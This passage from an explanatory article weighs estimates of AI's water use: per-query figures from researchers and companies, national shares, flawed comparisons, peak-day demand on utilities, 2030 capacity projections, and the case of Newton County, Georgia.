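| Average, ordinary queries only | 0.73 | 2.6 | 190 |
| Average, 10% long queries | 1.7 | 6.1 | 81 |
| Long reasoning query, median | 3.91 | 14.1 | 35 |
| Ren's 2026 figure | 4.2 | 15 | 33 |
| Ren's GPT-3 estimate, U.S. average | 4.7 | 16.9 | 30 |

Ren's 15 mL is therefore reasonable for a long reasoning response but about 14 times too high for an ordinary one. For 15 mL to be the average across all queries, about 35% of them would have to produce long reasoning responses. Oviedo and colleagues assumed 10%, based on 2025 usage data, and the share may well have risen since.

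### What the company figures count

Companies' own figures for a single query differ by a factor of more than 170, partly because they measure different things:

| Company | Water per query (mL) | Type of query | Water counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.26 | Median Gemini text prompt | On-site only |
| OpenAI | About 0.3 | "Average" ChatGPT query, length not given | Not stated, probably on-site only |
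| Mistral | 45 | 400-token response | Life cycle, including electricity and hardware |

OpenAI's water figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who gave it in June 2025 along with an energy figure of 0.34 Wh. The two figures imply about 0.9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, which is close to Google's on-site rate and far too low to include water used by power plants. Adding off-site water at Ren's rate brings OpenAI's figure to about 1.4 mL and Google's, as calculated earlier, to about 1.0 mL. Mistral's figure would still be more than 30 times as high as either. Differences in models, response lengths and hardware accounting could all contribute to the gap, but the companies have not published enough to show how much each one matters.

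CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use* reports that Ren warned against such comparisons at a science writers' conference in November 2025. Ren said that all the numbers could be correct in their own context, but that comparing them directly was "not really meaningful." When asked for the true figure, even for a quick query, Ren answered, "we don't know." The same uncertainty applies to the 15 mL figure Ren gave six months later.

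Disclosure had not improved much a year later. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, from November 2026, describes the available energy disclosures for leading models as single values from Google, OpenAI and researchers at Microsoft, some labeled only "average" or "typical."

None of these values covers agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps and may write far more text than a chatbot reply. Oviedo and colleagues suggest estimating the resources used by such a task from the total number of tokens the model generates. Scaling up their long-query estimate gives about 39 Wh of electricity and 140 mL of water for an agent that writes 50,000 tokens, and a 500 mL bottle of water for one that writes about 180,000. These figures leave out the energy for running other software and reading long documents, which can be substantial. However, Oviedo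 and colleagues expect better models, software and chips to cut energy use per query by a factor of 8 to 20.

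## Whether small figures per query mean that AI's water use does not matter

Masley's broadest objection doesn't depend on which estimate per query is right. The argument has three steps:

1. One query uses a negligible amount of water beside food, clothes or the 422 gallons (about 1,600 liters) that an average American's way of life consumes each day.
2. All U.S. data centers together took about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption in 2023, and AI accounted for only about a fifth of that.
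3. Data centers have rarely harmed the water supply of the places that host them, and most reports of such harm are misleading.

Ren's replies mainly concern the national share and the effects on particular places.

### A query compared with a day's water

Masley assumes about 2 mL per prompt, including off-site water, so 422 gallons would cover about 800,000 prompts. At the 15 mL that Ren now gives, it would cover about 106,000. An agent task that used a 500 mL bottle of water would add about 1/3,200 of the daily total, and a hundred such tasks a day would add about 3%. By either Masley's or Ren's figures, giving up ordinary chatbot use would save a person almost no water.

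The list of household goods in the same post is a weaker comparison. It equates the water used to make a pair of leather shoes, 8,000 liters, with 4 million prompts, and that for a pair of jeans with 5.4 million. Han and colleagues object to comparisons of this kind because life-cycle figures for farm products include rain held in the soil, which utilities could not have supplied to anyone. Data centers and power plants mostly use water from rivers, lakes and aquifers. For animal products, about 98% of the water goes into growing feed, and most of that is rain.

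This objection reduces the figure for the shoes but doesn't change the conclusion, since 2% of 8,000 liters is still as much water as 80,000 prompts use. It doesn't apply to Masley's chart of American crops, which counts only irrigation. It probably doesn't affect the 422-gallon figure either, because that figure is close to national freshwater consumption divided by the population.

### What the national share includes

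Masley estimates that data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of water a day in 2023, compared with national consumption of 132 billion. About 50 million gallons of the data centers' daily total was used on-site, and Masley attributes the rest to power plants, which would make off-site use three to four times on-site use.

Elsewhere in the post, however, Masley gives 0.48 liters on-site and 4.52 liters off-site per kilowatt-hour, and tells readers to multiply on-site water by 10.4 to get the total. Berkeley Lab's estimate of off-site use is about 12 times on-site use, or near 580 million gallons a day. The stated total is less than half of what either method gives:

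| Basis | Million gallons a day | Share of national consumption |
|---|---|---|
| On-site water only | 50 | 0.04% |
| Masley's stated total | 200–250 | 0.15–0.19% |
| On-site water times Masley's 10.4 | 520 | 0.39% |
| On-site water plus Berkeley Lab's off-site estimate | 630 | 0.48% |

Reservoir evaporation could explain much of the gap. If it makes up half of the off-site water, as Masley estimates for the average grid, excluding it reduces the figure in the last row to about 340 million gallons, or 0.26%. But Masley doesn't say that the 0.2% excludes hydropower. The corrected share is still below half a percent, and AI's part of it is about 0.1%, using Masley's figure of one-fifth.

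### Choosing what to compare it with

Ren replies that the same amount can look small or large depending on the comparison. Data centers' projected water use in 2028 is less than 10 days of leakage from U.S. public water systems, yet it exceeds Rhode Island's annual public supply. Figures from both sides support the leakage comparison. Masley says that pipes lose almost 20% of the country's drinking water, about 8 billion gallons a day. From Berkeley Lab's projections, Han and colleagues calculate that data centers will consume 33 to 54 billion gallons on site in 2028, which equals four to seven days of leaks at that rate.

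The two sides' forecasts for 2030 also differ less than their percentages do. Masley expects data centers to consume about 150 million gallons a day on-site. Han and colleagues project 174 to 314 million if WUE stays at its 2024 level, and 92 to 167 million if it falls by 10% a year. Masley's figure is 0.12% of all freshwater consumption, the denominator he uses, but 3.6% of the 4.2 billion gallons a day that users of public water systems consume. The smaller denominator is better for judging pressure on public water systems, because data centers get nearly all their on-site water from those systems and most farms don't.

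Masanet's rule is to compare consumption with consumption and withdrawals with withdrawals. Of the 18 studies in the review that compared data centers with other water users, only seven did so on a reasonably equal basis and cited their sources. Masley breaks this rule by dividing data centers' on-site consumption by the 40 billion gallons a day that public systems withdraw. Masley also compares the water that AI consumes in data centers with the water a utility delivers to Webster, Massachusetts, a town of 16,000. Masanet warns that comparisons with homes often contain the same error, since most of the water a home takes in goes down the drain rather than being consumed.

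The table below corrects all three comparisons. It uses Han and colleagues' consumption rates: 75% of withdrawals for data centers, 12% for towns and 5% to 15% for homes.

| On-site water in 2023 compared with | Consumption against withdrawals (invalid) | Withdrawals against withdrawals | Consumption against consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. public supply (all data centers) | 0.13% | 0.17% | 1.2% |
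| Towns like Webster (AI only) | 8 | 10 | 63 |
| Homes' indoor use (all data centers) | 360,000 | 480,000 | 2.4–7.2 million |

Comparisons with golf courses raise a different problem, the source of the water. Masley puts data centers' on-site water use at 3% of the golf industry's. According to Han and colleagues, golf courses get only 7% to 9% of their water from municipal systems. By these figures, data centers' on-site use equals a third or more of the golf industry's municipal water use.

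### Why the hottest day matters

Ren's main recent argument is about the capacity of pipes, pumps and treatment plants, which utilities have to build for the day of highest demand. Han and colleagues, writing in March 2026, raise this concern even though they call the annual totals "relatively modest." If WUE doesn't improve, they expect data centers in 2030 to account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems withdraw and 4% to 7% of what those systems' users consume.

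Other users together typically need 1.5 to 2.5 times their average on that day. Data centers that evaporate water only in hot weather concentrate their demand in a few weeks when everyone else also needs more. The peaking factor varies widely with the cooling system:

- **Cooling towers that run all year:** about 2.2, based on data from Phoenix, Arizona, and The Dalles, Oregon.
- **A data center in West Des Moines, Iowa, that evaporates water mainly in summer:** at least 6.45, estimated from monthly water use.
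- **Data centers served by Prince William Water in Virginia:** 10 in 2024, measured across the group.
- **A Microsoft campus in Wisconsin:** more than 30, based on a planned peak of 700,000 gallons a day and an average of about 23,000.

Some of these figures are measurements, and others are plans or inferences. In Lebanon, Indiana, Meta's water agreement lists a peak of 8 million gallons a day and an average of 4 million, which gives a factor of 2. Han and colleagues treat that average as a placeholder. Based on the performance of Meta's existing data centers, they calculate that the average will be at most 1.27 million gallons a day, which raises the factor to at least 6.3. The substitution is reasonable, but nobody can check it until the site is running.

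High peaks matter because the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and moving water between them over long distances is rarely practical. In a 2006 federal survey, average spare treatment capacity was 0.84 million gallons a day for systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people and 9.41 million for those serving more than 500,000. A data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling needs roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons on its peak day, and more in a hot climate. The survey is old, but Han and colleagues argue that conditions have probably not improved.

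### The projection for 2030

Han and colleagues estimate the new capacity that data centers will need between 2024 and 2030 as follows:

1. They take water and energy data from the reports of 12 companies. The average WUE is 0.55 liters per kilowatt-hour for large technology companies' own sites and 0.65 for companies that rent out data center space. They assume zero for smaller data centers.
2. They multiply these values by electricity projections based on Berkeley Lab's scenarios, in which data centers' total demand grows by 13% or 27% a year, and convert consumption into withdrawals.
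3. They divide annual withdrawals by 365 and multiply by a peaking factor of 4.5. They base this factor on an estimate of 3.5 to 3.7 for Northern Virginia's data centers as a group, plus a 25% reserve.

In the high-growth case, average withdrawals reach 402 million gallons a day in 2030, which requires a capacity of 1,809 million gallons a day. Subtracting the 2024 requirement leaves 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity. The authors reviewed 17 water projects and valued this new capacity at $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day.

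| Annual change in WUE | New capacity, low growth (million gallons a day) | New capacity, high growth (million gallons a day) | Value across both cases (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 697 | 1,451 | 7–58 |
| 5% reduction | 431 | 972 | 4–39 |
| 10% reduction | 227 | 604 | 2–24 |

The paper compares the peak figures in the top row with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day, which makes data centers' demand look larger than it is. Their average demand would rise by 155 to 323 million gallons a day, or 16% to 32% of New York's. Han and colleagues do say that the pooled capacity could not supply the city on its own peak days, and that data centers in different regions peak on different dates. The national total therefore indicates how much capacity utilities may have to build, though data centers would never draw that much on a single day.

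The bottom row may be too low because it keeps the peaking factor at 4.5 while annual water use falls. A data center that saves water by evaporating it on fewer days may still need just as much on the hottest day. But if operators stop using evaporative cooling, the peak nearly disappears.

The projection also covers all data centers rather than AI alone. At the Wisconsin campus, Microsoft plans to use the water for its non-AI servers.

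### Newton County, Georgia

The only place Masley has found where data centers seem to have contributed to higher water costs is Newton County, east of Atlanta, where Meta has a data center. Masley considers the harm overstated even there. Meta uses about 2% of the county's water, and a pharmaceutical plant may use up to 4%. Masley attributes the dry wells in a widely shared *New York Times* story to sediment from construction, since the data center had not yet opened and doesn't draw on groundwater. The water authority's budget documents list a second Meta campus, inflation, and uncertainty in the housing market as reasons for speeding up investment.

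Han and colleagues focus on later events. In 2025, a new data center project reportedly asked for about 6 million gallons a day, which the county could not supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the authority told the *Times*. The newspaper also reported that water rates would rise by 33% over two years, compared with a usual 2% a year, unless the county found outside funding. That increase would also pay for other industry and future growth, so data centers are responsible for only part of it.

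The two accounts are compatible because Meta's 2% figure measures an existing site's water use, while the 6 million gallons is the reserved capacity sought for a new one.

The difference matters for Masley's argument that data centers can make water cheaper. Masley cites research in which a 1% increase in a utility's output goes with a 0.16% fall in its unit costs, and reasons that a large, reliable buyer helps pay for the system. Suppose the new project had a peaking factor of 4.5:

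- **Capacity:** The county would have to build for 6 million gallons a day. At Han and colleagues' unit costs, that is worth $60 million to $240 million.
- **Sales:** The project would buy an average of 1.33 million gallons a day. At the average U.S. commercial price that Masley gives, $5.56 per thousand gallons, this brings in about $2.7 million a year.
- **Sales to a steady buyer:** A factory that used 6 million gallons every day would need the same capacity and pay about $12.2 million a year.

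A buyer with sharp peaks therefore contributes much less toward the capacity it needs, unless the utility charges for reserving it.

Masley comes closest to addressing peak demand when he warns that journalists exaggerate consumption by reporting the permitted maximum as daily use, because companies apply for enough water to cover the worst case. This is correct, but a utility must still be able to deliver the amount it has promised. In California, regulators can stop new connections once a system has committed all its capacity, even if its customers are using far less.

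A lack of reported harm can also mean that a utility had no water to offer. Loudoun County in Virginia, one of Masley's examples of a place that has coped well, has many data centers with dry cooling. Their combined water use peaked at 10.9 million gallons a day in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that the peak would have been 20 to 50 million if all of them had used evaporative cooling. The local utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022. Dry cooling avoided that demand but required more electricity in summer.

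### Who pays, and whether data centers will keep evaporating water

The capacity argument is based only on on-site water use, so it holds even if off-site water is not counted. Its importance depends on who pays for new infrastructure and on how future data centers are cooled.

Companies often pay for water infrastructure. Han and colleagues cite Amazon's commitment of up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana and Microsoft's $25 million in Leesburg, Virginia. Masley lists similar deals in Iowa, Washington State and Arizona as benefits to the towns. Ren and his coauthors want such payments to become the norm. Under their "Pipe Neutral" proposal, data centers would add as much water capacity as they reserve, leaving the existing surplus for the community.

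Money doesn't remove every limit on water supply. A new source can take 20 years or more to develop. In Botetourt County, Virginia, where Google plans a data center, expanding its allocation from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day "will limit the water supply available" to the rest of the service area, according to a county record.

Better cooling could weaken the argument more than payments do. Masanet calculates that with coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler can serve AI servers without chillers until the outside air reaches about 40°C, which is rare in most climates. Storage tanks can also reduce a data center's peak demand on the utility. Han and colleagues answer that tanks help for hours rather than for month-long heat waves, and that about 20% of the load in liquid-cooled AI racks still needs air cooling at lower temperatures. Meta expects its Lebanon data center to use no water for most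 of the year, but it has reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days, and the full supply is not due until 2031.
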